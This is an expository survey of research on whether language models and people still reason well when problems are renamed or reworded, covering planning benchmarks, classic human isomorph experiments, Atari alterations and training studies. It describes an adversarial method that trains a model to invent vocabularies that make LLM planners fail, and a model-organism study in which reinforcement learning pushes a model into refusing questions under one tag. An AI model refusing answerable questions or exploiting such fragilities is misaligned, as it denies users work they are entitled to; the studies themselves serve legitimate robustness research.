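| GPT-5.5 Thinking Medium | 85.1 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 86.4 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 |

Claude Opus 5's performance hardly changed when generic symbols replaced the usual names, and GPT-5.5's improved. The usual names may have led GPT-5.5 to give the textbook answer for a similar epidemic model, even though a small difference in the equations called for a different answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with generic symbols.

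Adding a story can also make a problem harder, so meaningful words do not always help. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared plain games with versions that had a richer theme but the same underlying problem. Most models scored a few points lower on the themed versions, though some occasionally did better.

A test of writing formal specifications found a larger drop. In *ALIAS* (2026), models read a description of a system and wrote a specification in TLA+, a language for describing precisely how a system behaves. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct on 28.3% of samples with the original descriptions and 18.2% with renamed ones. It passed 18 tasks before the renaming that it failed afterward, but 14 of them required a particular name that the description never mentioned. Opus 4.8 had presumably supplied those names from memory of published specifications. Its passes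 on these tasks are good evidence of recall, but a model working only from the description would have failed them in both versions. Among the tasks that didn't require a missing name, four went from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, a net loss of only two.

Even if recent models depend less on names, other changes of wording still cause them serious trouble. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each lost at least 60 points when the question began "does it not follow that". This wording negates the question and leaves the names the same, but models handled other negated forms much better.

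### The cost of longer reasoning

Models often maintain their scores on renamed tasks by reasoning for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost as many of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks when random strings replaced the original names, but its solutions took substantially more reasoning tokens. Extra time didn't always help. DeepSeek R1 spent more than half an hour on a handful of renamed tasks and got all of them wrong.

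*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* reports that R1's average output in Blocksworld was about 14,200 tokens with ordinary names and 25,700 with random English words.

The extra reasoning tokens used on renamed tasks matter most on large problems. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan. At that rate, a limit of 65,536 tokens, which Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached on renamed tasks, would allow plans of up to about 1,400 steps. If renaming doubled the rate, the maximum would fall to about 700 steps.

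Corrêa and colleagues paid about $100 to run GPT-5 on all 720 tasks, or only 14 cents each. But LAMA needs just one processor core and 8 GiB of memory.

### Names chosen to mislead

*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* used names selected to cause mistakes, whereas random strings are merely unfamiliar. The researchers trained a small language model to invent vocabularies, rewarding it when DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to plan with them and when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution.

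The researchers then tried the vocabularies on two other reasoning models, R1 and o4-mini. Besides Blocksworld, they used two simple grid worlds, in which an agent had to reach an object or fetch a key and unlock a door. The table gives success rates when the model had to write the whole plan at once.

| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random words | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object | DeepSeek R1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
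| | o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek R1 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| | o4-mini | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek R1 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| | o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Running out of tokens can't explain all of these failures. In the task of reaching an object, R1 wrote less on average with the misleading names than with the ordinary ones. It also corrected itself far less, using words such as "wait" about 61 times per answer with ordinary names but four times with the vocabularies on which it failed most often. It seems to have accepted bad plans too readily.

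So R1 and o4-mini did not rely only on the rules. But ordinary users will rarely encounter words chosen to make a model fail, and both models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Whether training on renamed tests closed the gap

Sceptics can accept the recent scores but attribute them to practice on renamed problems. Such planning problems have been public for years, and anyone can generate more. A developer could train a model on thousands of problems written in random strings, rewarding it whenever a validator accepted its plan. The gap might then shrink even if the model remained fragile on other kinds of test. The newly generated tasks rule out memorised plans but not this kind of practice.

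Google DeepMind certainly had the opportunity to train Gemini on Mystery Blocksworld problems. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), which shares authors with the Google DeepMind study of graphs, used a dataset of these problems similar to the published one. This doesn't show that anyone trained Gemini on them. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised half of their domains even when random strings replaced the names. This is also consistent with the sceptics' explanation, although the model did nearly as well on the domains it didn't recognise.

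*ALIAS* shows that training on a task can raise a model's score on a renamed version of it. When the researchers graded the specification's behaviour instead of its names, training the model Qwen on a task improved its results by 7.6 points with the original description and by 4.2 points with the renamed one, so more than half of the benefit survived renaming. A high score on a renamed test therefore doesn't show that a model never trained on the original.

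The strength of this objection depends on what the models learned from the practice. A model that learned to work out any new vocabulary from the rules does depend less on names, however it acquired the skill. The objection is stronger if the skill is limited to well-known domains or to PDDL files full of random strings. R1's and o4-mini's scores fell when names were misleading, which gives some reason to suspect such limits, at least in models from 2025.

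Domains that no model could have practised on are a better test of this. *LeanPlan* (2026) included three that weren't public before the experiments. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic (a rule for estimating how many steps remain) and a machine-checked proof that it never overestimates. A planner using these heuristics solved 67 tasks in the new domains, compared with 51 for Scorpion, a leading planner that also finds shortest plans. The advantage was proportionally about the same in ten published domains, where it solved 281 tasks and Scorpion 221. So GPT-5.6 Sol can work from rules it hasn't seen before, at least when it can write code and check its proofs. But this wasn't a renaming test, and a new domain written in random strings would be a harder test.

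## Whether people pass the same tests

A drop after renaming counts heavily against a model only if a capable reasoner wouldn't show one. People are the obvious comparison.

### Disks and monsters

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three disks of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the solver must move them one at a time into a goal arrangement. In a disguised version, three monsters of different sizes each hold a small, medium or large globe, and they change the sizes of their globes according to rules of etiquette. Each monster corresponds to a disk, and the size of its globe corresponds to the peg that disk is on.

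| Disks | Monsters |
|---|---|
| smallest disk | largest monster |
| largest disk | smallest monster |
| the peg a disk is on | the size of a monster's globe |
| only the top disk on a peg can move | if several monsters have globes of the same size, only the largest can change its globe |
| a disk can't go on top of a smaller one | a monster can't change its globe to a size that a larger monster is holding |

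In one version of the disk puzzle, all the disks start on the first peg and must end on the third. In the matching monster puzzle, all the monsters start with small globes and need large ones. Both puzzles take seven moves. In the monster puzzle, the largest monster changes its globe to large, the middle one changes its to medium, and the largest changes its to medium. The smallest then changes its to large, the largest changes its to small, the middle one changes its to large, and the largest changes its back to large.

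John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared such versions in *Psychological Differences Among Problem Isomorphs* (1977). According to *Thinking With a Mouse*, their participants averaged less than two minutes with the disks and 29 minutes with the monsters. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the original puzzle, which was the easiest.

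They attributed the differences to several burdens that add up, including learning the rules, applying them and keeping the situation in mind. *Thinking With a Mouse* puts more weight on what people know about physical objects. A disk stays the same size when it moves, and anyone can see when it is at the bottom of a stack. Globes that grow and shrink break these expectations, so people have to check every move against the written rules. This explanation is supported by another result, in which people needed only about half as long when the monsters passed globes around instead of changing their size, although both versions were about monsters and globes.

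In this example, names and settings carried information for people too. The participants could reason, since they eventually solved the monster puzzle, but the wording greatly affected how long they took.

### Cards and beer

Wording can also affect whether people find the answer at all. In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4.

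Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, gave students in Florida a version of the task about drinking. The student plays a police officer checking the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card stands for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the four visible sides are beer, Coke, 16 and 22. The cards to turn over are beer and 16. Nearly three-quarters of the students got this right, while none solved the abstract version.

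The cards match one to one, but more than the names has changed. The police officer accepts the rule and looks for people who break it, whereas in the original task the participant has to decide whether the rule is true. Some of the improvement may come from this difference.

Griggs and Cox also tried two themes that had helped British participants in earlier studies, but neither helped their American students. They concluded that a theme helps when it reminds people of relevant experience, such as under-age drinkers breaking the law. By that account, the students did well on the familiar version partly because they remembered relevant experience.

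The students' gap could be taken to excuse a large gap in a model, or to count against the students as well. I think it does partly count against the students, because if they had been applying a general method for testing "if" statements, they would have solved the abstract version too. But it doesn't show that they can't reason about anything else. Likewise, a model's failure on one renamed task is evidence about its method for that task, and a broader claim requires failures on many tasks.

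### Noticing a likeness and using it

People can fail to transfer a solution because they don't notice that two problems are alike, or because they notice but can't work out how the parts correspond. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, designed experiments that separate these failures.

Their main problem concerns a patient with a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so the general splits the army into small groups and sends one down each road.

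In one experiment, participants worked from booklets whose instructions said that the story might give them some hints. Of the 47 who read about the attack, 76% proposed at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of the 50 who read no story. A third group of 45 read about a general who sends soldiers down the same roads to stage an impressive parade, and 49% of them proposed at least part of the solution. The soldiers' movements were the same in both stories, but they solved different problems. The attack story helped more, so the participants didn't just copy the movements.

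In another experiment, participants memorised the attack story and two irrelevant stories for what they thought was a memory test. When the researchers then said that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, 11 of 12 participants found the full solution. Far fewer found it without this hint. *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a textbook chapter, reports that across the whole series of experiments, about 10% of participants solved the tumour problem unaided, 30% after reading the story, and 75 to 92% with both the story and the hint.

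These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people noticed the likeness on their own. Let *b* be the share who would solve the problem without the story, *n* the share of the others who notice the likeness, and *u* the share of those who can then use it:

success rate = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *n* × *u*

If everyone who gets the hint notices the likeness, *n* is 1 with the hint. If *b* is 10%, the success rates with the hint imply that *u* is between 72 and 91%. The 30% success rate without the hint then implies that *n* is only 24 to 31% without it. So most people could use the story, but perhaps only one in four noticed without the hint that it was relevant.

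Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that the hint helped significantly. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) add that novices in subjects such as statistics and programming often use worked examples as guides. They also say that people transfer solutions much less often when the problems come from different fields and look dissimilar.

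The fortress and tumour problems are not isomorphic, as Gick and Holyoak point out. For example, the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The experiments therefore measure whether people can reuse an idea, which is different from solving a renamed problem that states all its rules. They are most relevant to models that may have learned to solve Blocksworld and are then given a renamed version.

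A dictionary that translates the new names serves as a hint for models, though it reveals far more than the hint Gick and Holyoak gave their participants. It helped GPT-4 only a little with Mystery Blocksworld, so failing to notice the likeness to Blocksworld can't have been its main problem. o4-mini was more like Gick and Holyoak's participants, since it recovered nearly all the performance it had lost on one task once the researchers asked it to translate the names. QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld without a hint, even when the names were random strings.

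### Games with an unfamiliar look

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested people on something closer to a true renaming. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways, such as replacing every object with a plain coloured block. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The table shows the averages.

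| Version | Minutes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects are plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
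| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

The plain blocks are like an anonymised version, and the ice-cream spikes are like a deceptive one. Both made people much slower, and the deceptive version slowed them more. The new ladders are a rule change, because climbing them takes different actions. In another version, the researchers reversed the arrow keys, which only renames the actions, and people took about three minutes.

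The players' routes suggest that the plain blocks slowed them down because they no longer knew what the goal was. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is easier in this respect, because the prompt states the goal and every rule.

The hardest version may have been harder than its average suggests, because many people gave up and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing.

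Dubey and colleagues also trained a computer agent that learned by trial and error and was rewarded for exploring. The full game was too hard for it, so it played a smaller one. Disguising the objects, hiding them among decoys or disguising the empty space did not significantly change how long it took to learn. It needed nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, perhaps because its neural network was built to treat similar images similarly.

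So on most of the redrawn versions the agent had no renaming gap, while people had a large one. But the agent wasn't the better reasoner. On a small game of this kind, it took about four million key presses, while people took about 3,000 with the original pictures and 6,500 with the new ones. Changing the pictures didn't hurt the agent because it had never known what a ladder or a key was. People had a large gap because they relied on that knowledge, which made them over a thousand times faster than the agent with the original pictures.

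That knowledge can also mislead people. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards, 30 participants went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Altered Atari games

The agent in that experiment learned every version from scratch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents on ordinary Atari games and then altered the games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 alterations.

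People also played 15 of the games, and the final data include 128 players. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. The table shows average scores for people and for agents trained by two common methods, PPO and IMPALA, before and after six of the alterations.

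| Game and alteration | What changes | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player turns red | Appearance | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | Appearance | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move three pixels | Layout | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | Layout | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
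| Freeway: the cars stop | Rules | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: the opponent freezes as the ball approaches the player | Rules | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

Only the first two are renamings, and they ruined the PPO agent's play. An agent trained the same way on masks that showed only where the objects were scored about the same in both versions of each game (96 and 96 in Boxing, 259 and 256 in Breakout). So the first agent failed because it relied on colours, which it could have ignored.

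The other alterations change the layout or the rules. Most of the rule changes make the game easier, and Delfosse and colleagues argue that an agent that gets worse at an easier game must have learned a shortcut. In Pong, for instance, the opponent normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the opponent instead of the ball. Results from these alterations are good evidence about how the agents play, but they don't test renaming.

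The human results are weaker than they look. People always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and no comparison group kept playing the original. They could also keep learning during the altered game, while the agents could not. Their scores had little room to fall in the two renamed games, since they were losing at Boxing in both versions and their 8 points in Breakout were far below the PPO agent's 391.

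Some changes also seem to affect the scoring. When Asterix becomes Obelix in the game *Asterix*, people's average score rises from 1,358 to 20,384. But the score of a player that moves at random also rises, from 219 to 2,063, so much of the increase probably comes from the changed game awarding more points.

Even with these problems, the agents' collapse after a change of colour is striking, and it's hard to imagine a person who was good at Breakout failing in the same way.

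### Levers and doors

Language models know far more than these game-playing agents, so they are a fairer match for people. In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (April 2026), Xiang, Ma and colleagues compared four models with 80 people from a 2018 study. The task is to open a door by pushing two of seven levers in the right order. The solver has 30 attempts to find all three solutions.

The puzzle has two possible structures. In the one-to-many structure, a single first lever unlocks three others, any of which then gives access to the door. In the many-to-one structure, any of three first levers unlocks the same second lever. The positions and colours change from puzzle to puzzle, but the structure stays the same.

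The researchers first gave each model a puzzle without help. In a second experiment, the prompt included all three solutions to an earlier puzzle with the same structure but a different layout, such as "Push LOWERLEFT lever, then push UPPERLEFT lever, then try door". The table shows the average number of attempts. The last three columns combine the results for the two structures.

| Solver | One-to-many, no example | Many-to-one, no example | Both, no example | Both, after an example | Reduction |
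|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.4 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 17.4 | −10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 10.5% |

Only people and Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount. Experience with an earlier puzzle cut the attempts people needed to find their first solution from 9.0 to 5.0, but no model found its first solution significantly faster. Gemini improved at the second solution, where its average fell from 3.3 attempts to 1.1. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply a known structure immediately, whereas models first have to find one solution in the new setting, a difference they call qualitative.

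That seems too strong. Without any example, Gemini needed 4.8 attempts to find its first solution, slightly fewer than people needed after experience with an earlier puzzle, so it had little room to improve. The example also can't show which lever plays which role in the new layout. Knowing the structure helps most after the first solution, when the roles of some levers are known, and that is when Gemini benefited.

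The two groups also learned differently. The models read their example, whereas people in the earlier study worked the levers themselves and may have become better at using them. And people don't always transfer a structure immediately. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), participants practised a version in which things move and then solved versions in which things change size. The practice made no difference on the first trial, and a benefit appeared only by the third.

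The researchers also argue that models favour one structure over the other and people don't. This is clear for GPT-5.2, which found all three solutions in every one-to-many puzzle but in only two-thirds of the many-to-one puzzles. It is less clear for the other models. People needed 2.6 more attempts for many-to-one puzzles, compared with 1.9 more for Gemini, but people's results varied too much for the difference to be significant.

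Presentation strongly affected some models' success rates. When GPT-5.2 was given the puzzle only as images, its success rate fell from 100% to 39% on one-to-many puzzles and from 67% to 10% on many-to-one ones. Gemini still solved every puzzle.

### Memory, paper and time

People have to keep a puzzle's current state in mind or write it down. *Thinking With a Mouse* tested how much this matters by letting 20 students solve the monster puzzle on a screen, where they could click to change a globe and see the result. These students took about half as long as six students with pen and paper, who averaged 42 minutes. The screen didn't help with the disk puzzle, because people can easily picture the disks moving.

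The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper group was tiny and had to think aloud. An earlier group of students averaged 14 minutes on paper, a third of the time, so the human gap also depends greatly on who takes the test.

A language model has the full rules in its prompt and can use its written reasoning as scratch paper. If the prompt forbids written reasoning, as it did when Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, the model is more like a person solving the monster puzzle in their head. A large gap under those conditions is weaker evidence against the model than the same gap when written reasoning is allowed.

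Time affects the comparison too. Psychologists often let people work until they finish and report how long they took, while researchers usually count the problems that models solve. With a limit of ten minutes, most of Hayes and Simon's participants would probably have solved the disk puzzle and failed the monster puzzle, which would look like a large renaming gap, but without a limit they would mostly have differed in how long each puzzle took. Reasoning models also tend to take longer on renamed problems.

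None of these experiments gave people Mystery Blocksworld. Its small problems need only a few steps, so a patient adult with the rules, a pencil and an hour could probably solve many, though slowly and with mistakes. If so, the human results are a reason to excuse a model for slowing down or making more mistakes, but not for failing almost completely, as GPT-4 did.

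## Whether training in one setting produces skill that survives renaming

When researchers test a finished model, they usually don't know what it was trained on, so its score can have several explanations. They can remove much of this uncertainty by training a model themselves. They choose the names and stories in the training data, train the model until it does well, and then test it with different names and stories.

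On the memorisation view, most of the improvement from training should vanish when the task is renamed. If training teaches a method instead, the improvement should survive unless the new words hide something the model needs. Qwen's result falls between these predictions, as slightly more than half of what it gained from training on the tasks in *ALIAS* survived renaming. Other experiments vary the training, so they can show what affects whether the improvement survives. Most use small models because training is expensive, and their exact numbers may not hold for large ones.

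### Arithmetic about zoos and schools

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models from scratch so that they controlled all of the training data. Each model had 100 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

The models learned to solve arithmetic word problems. A program makes each problem by drawing a graph in which each point is a quantity and the arrows show which other quantities it depends on. The program can turn the same graph into a story about animals in zoos or one about schools in cities. A problem needs between 2 and 20 arithmetic operations, and the longer ones are much harder.

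In the main experiment, each model first learned to predict 10 billion tokens of worked problems, a stage called pre-training. Almost all of these were zoo problems of every length. School problems made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10% of the text and never needed more than two operations, so the models saw no long solutions about schools at this stage. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems of every length, half about zoos and half about schools.

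Reinforcement learning did not produce transfer to school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training text. It did when they made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. This sparse exposure raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 60 percentage points. An attempt counted as solving a problem only if the final answer and every intermediate quantity were correct.

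Such a threshold is expected, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, and a model that never solves a school problem has none. A model that could already solve short school problems had some successes to strengthen, but the rewards of the models with the least exposure stayed flat throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many school problems the models met during reinforcement learning. The table combines these experiments with the main one.

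| School problems in pre-training | School share of reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with two operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1% or 10% with two operations | 50% | Success, even with 20 operations |
| 1% with two operations | 0% or 1% | Little transfer |
| 1% with two operations | 10% | Gain of more than 76 points |
| 0.1% with 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

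The last row is the clearest case of a skill surviving a change of story. During reinforcement learning, the model trained only on zoo problems, but it became much better at school problems. Its earlier training had included some long solutions about schools. A model whose earlier school examples were all two-step solutions gained little from reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone, and needed to train on some school problems as well.

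This experiment does not establish 1% as a general threshold. Here, 1% amounts to 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text about schools. The models also had no other source of English, so a model pre-trained without school problems had never read about schools. The stories leave some relations unstated. For example, a solver may have to know that the total number of schools in a city is the sum of its elementary schools, high schools and medical schools. The short school problems could teach this, so the failures without them partly reflect missing information. A commercial model has read about schools, ferries and squirrels, and will usually start well above the threshold when a renamed problem uses such words.

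The researchers also compared the steps in correct school solutions with those in zoo problems. On problems with up to ten operations, the models mostly reproduced arrangements of steps from the zoo problems. On longer problems they produced more new arrangements, especially if their training had included enough text about schools. So the models reused familiar arrangements under new names, as the broader version of the memorisation view predicts, but they weren't limited to familiar ones.

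### Ten planning domains and two new ones

The result for planning is less encouraging. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) prepared 40,000 examples from ten planning domains, including Blocksworld. Each example contained the PDDL rules, a problem and a valid plan. They used four-fifths of the examples for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen-3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

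After three passes through the examples, the model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains. It produced no valid plans for 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains it hadn't trained on.

Rover and Briefcase differ in their actions and goals as well as their names, so this wasn't a renaming test. A person who had learned only chess would also lose at first at another board game. Still, a score of zero shows that the model hadn't learned a general way to plan from stated rules.

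The failed plans had correct syntax and relatively rarely broke an action's preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. If the model had simply reproduced plans from its training, it would have used actions that didn't exist in the new domains. It seems to have learned to find legal actions, but not to choose the ones that lead to an unfamiliar goal.

Belcamino and colleagues then trained three variants to find out what the model depended on.

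The anonymised variant replaced the names of actions, facts and objects with labels such as "a_0", "p_3" and "o_7". The labels were reassigned for every problem, so one that meant "pick up" in one problem could mean something else in the next. To make this easier to learn, training began with ordinary names and replaced them more and more often until every problem was anonymised. The test problems were anonymised too.

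In the compact variant, the names stayed the same but the plans lost their timestamps, brackets and end marker.

The verifier-reward variant began with one pass of supervised training in the compact format, followed by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several plans for each problem, and the reward for each depended on the validator's result. The reward was 1 for a plan that reached the goal, 0.1 for a legal plan that fell short, 0 for faulty syntax and −0.1 for a broken precondition. The model could be rewarded for a solution that wasn't in the examples because it didn't have to match a particular plan.

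All three variants also scored zero on Rover and Briefcase. The table shows the percentage of valid plans each variant produced on the ten trained domains, with the averages for the other eight domains calculated from the published scores.

| Variant | All ten domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Other eight domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names and format | 82.9 | 90 | 98 | 80.1 |
| New names for every problem | 71.4 | 100 | 0 | 76.8 |
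| Compact format | 72.2 | 4 | 99 | 77.4 |
| Compact format, then verifier reward | 78.1 | 92 | 98 | 73.9 |

The 11.5-point drop under anonymisation, which Belcamino and colleagues take as a sign that the model was sensitive to names, comes mostly from the Maintenance domain, where the score fell from 98% to zero. Across the other nine domains, the average fell by only about two points, from 81.2% to 79.3%. Most of the drop under the compact format also came from one domain, Blocksworld.

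Each variant was trained only once, so some of these collapses may be due to chance variation in training. Even with ordinary names, the Blocksworld score fell from 96% to 50% and then rose back up to 90% over the three passes.

The average for the anonymised variant therefore understates how well a small model can learn to cope with new names. In nine of the ten domains, the model learned to plan almost as well when the names were meaningless and changed in every problem. It must have used the structure of the rules, at least to recognise which domain it was in. But this ability didn't help it in a domain with a new structure, so coping with new names is a much narrower skill than planning.

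The researchers never gave the model trained on ordinary names an anonymised test, which would have measured directly how much of its skill survived renaming. Using new labels for each problem also removed both the meaning of the names and their consistency between problems. A variant in which "a_0" always meant "pick up" would have removed only the meaning. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, and suspect that consistency was important in Maintenance.

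A gap can remain even when a model trains on renamed problems and doesn't have to plan. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate problem descriptions into PDDL, which an ordinary planner then solved. The reward depended on whether the planner succeeded. The system solved 98% of Blocksworld problems but only 71% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, although the researchers treat both as in-domain. Names make no difference to the planner, so the model must have made more mistakes when translating the renamed descriptions, as the lost-information view would predict.

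### Imitating answers or earning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning might tie a model more closely to the wording of its training examples than reinforcement learning does, because it trains the model to imitate even the details that don't matter.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a model that handles both text and images. In a card game, the model combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through street scenes. The researchers trained the same starting model further with each method, then tested the resulting models on two kinds of change.

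The rule changes altered what the cards or actions meant. Jacks, queens and kings each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, training used compass directions and the test used relative ones such as left and right. The visual changes kept the rules the same. The model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and was tested in other cities. The table gives the percentage scores after each change, which are comparable only within a row because the tests used different measures.

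| Task | Change | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Rules | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation | Rules | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards | Visual | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation | Visual | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved the score in every row, and supervised training lowered it. Only the change of suit is close to a renaming, because a card's colour has no effect on the sum. On that test, reinforcement learning raised the score by about 18 points and supervised training lowered it by about 10. A new city is less like a renaming because it changes the scenery as well as the routes.

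The change to the face cards is almost the opposite of a renaming, since the word "king" stays the same and its value changes. The prompt states the new value, but training in which kings always count as 10 doesn't reward a model for using that line. Reinforcement learning added only three points here, so the paper's title fits the visual results better than the results for rules.

Chu and colleagues needed some supervised training before reinforcement learning was effective, and so did Belcamino and colleagues, whose untrained model earned almost no rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning works by itself. Belcamino and colleagues' model also produced no valid plans in a new domain after training with the verifier reward. Rewarding results seems to make a model less dependent on particular wordings, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns a method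 that works under different rules.

### The same questions under two tags

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse even when almost nothing has changed. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this happens and described it in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They apparently presented an earlier version, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

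The researchers put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question, using identical questions under both tags. They then wrote example answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, which shows which character the model is imitating.

They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on 1,500 of these answers, half from each character. Afterwards, it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, regardless of the tag. Its accuracy was 40% under both tags.

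The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions with tag A only. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose to 63% under tag A and fell to zero under tag B, where Alice refuses. Training under tag B instead had the opposite effect.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this as selection among policies that the model already has. A policy is a rule for choosing a response, and Alice and Bob are two policies. Suppose that the model uses policy *i* with probability *wᵢ*, and that this policy earns an average reward of *rᵢ* on the training questions. The average reward overall is then

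*R* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*

In their simplified analysis, each probability depends on an adjustable score *ηᵢ*, with *wᵢ* proportional to *e* raised to the power *ηᵢ*. Training changes each score at the rate

*wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *R*)

A policy therefore becomes more likely if it earns more than the current average, and less likely if it earns less. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under tag A, Bob earns nothing, and the model uses each half the time. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. This continues until the model almost always acts as Alice. The calculation doesn't include what Alice does under tag B, so nothing discourages the refusals.

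The model fails despite having the knowledge, since it answers the same questions correctly under the other tag. This makes any renaming test harder to interpret. A score of zero under new words normally suggests that a model's skill depends entirely on the old words, but here it means that training has selected a policy that doesn't use the skill. Such selection could also affect unwanted behaviour.

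The researchers repeated the experiment with three other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. They also replaced the tags with two real question sets, one on reading comprehension and one on science. In each case, training on one set reduced performance on the other to zero. When they used six tags and trained on three of them, accuracy reached roughly 60% on those three and was zero on the rest.

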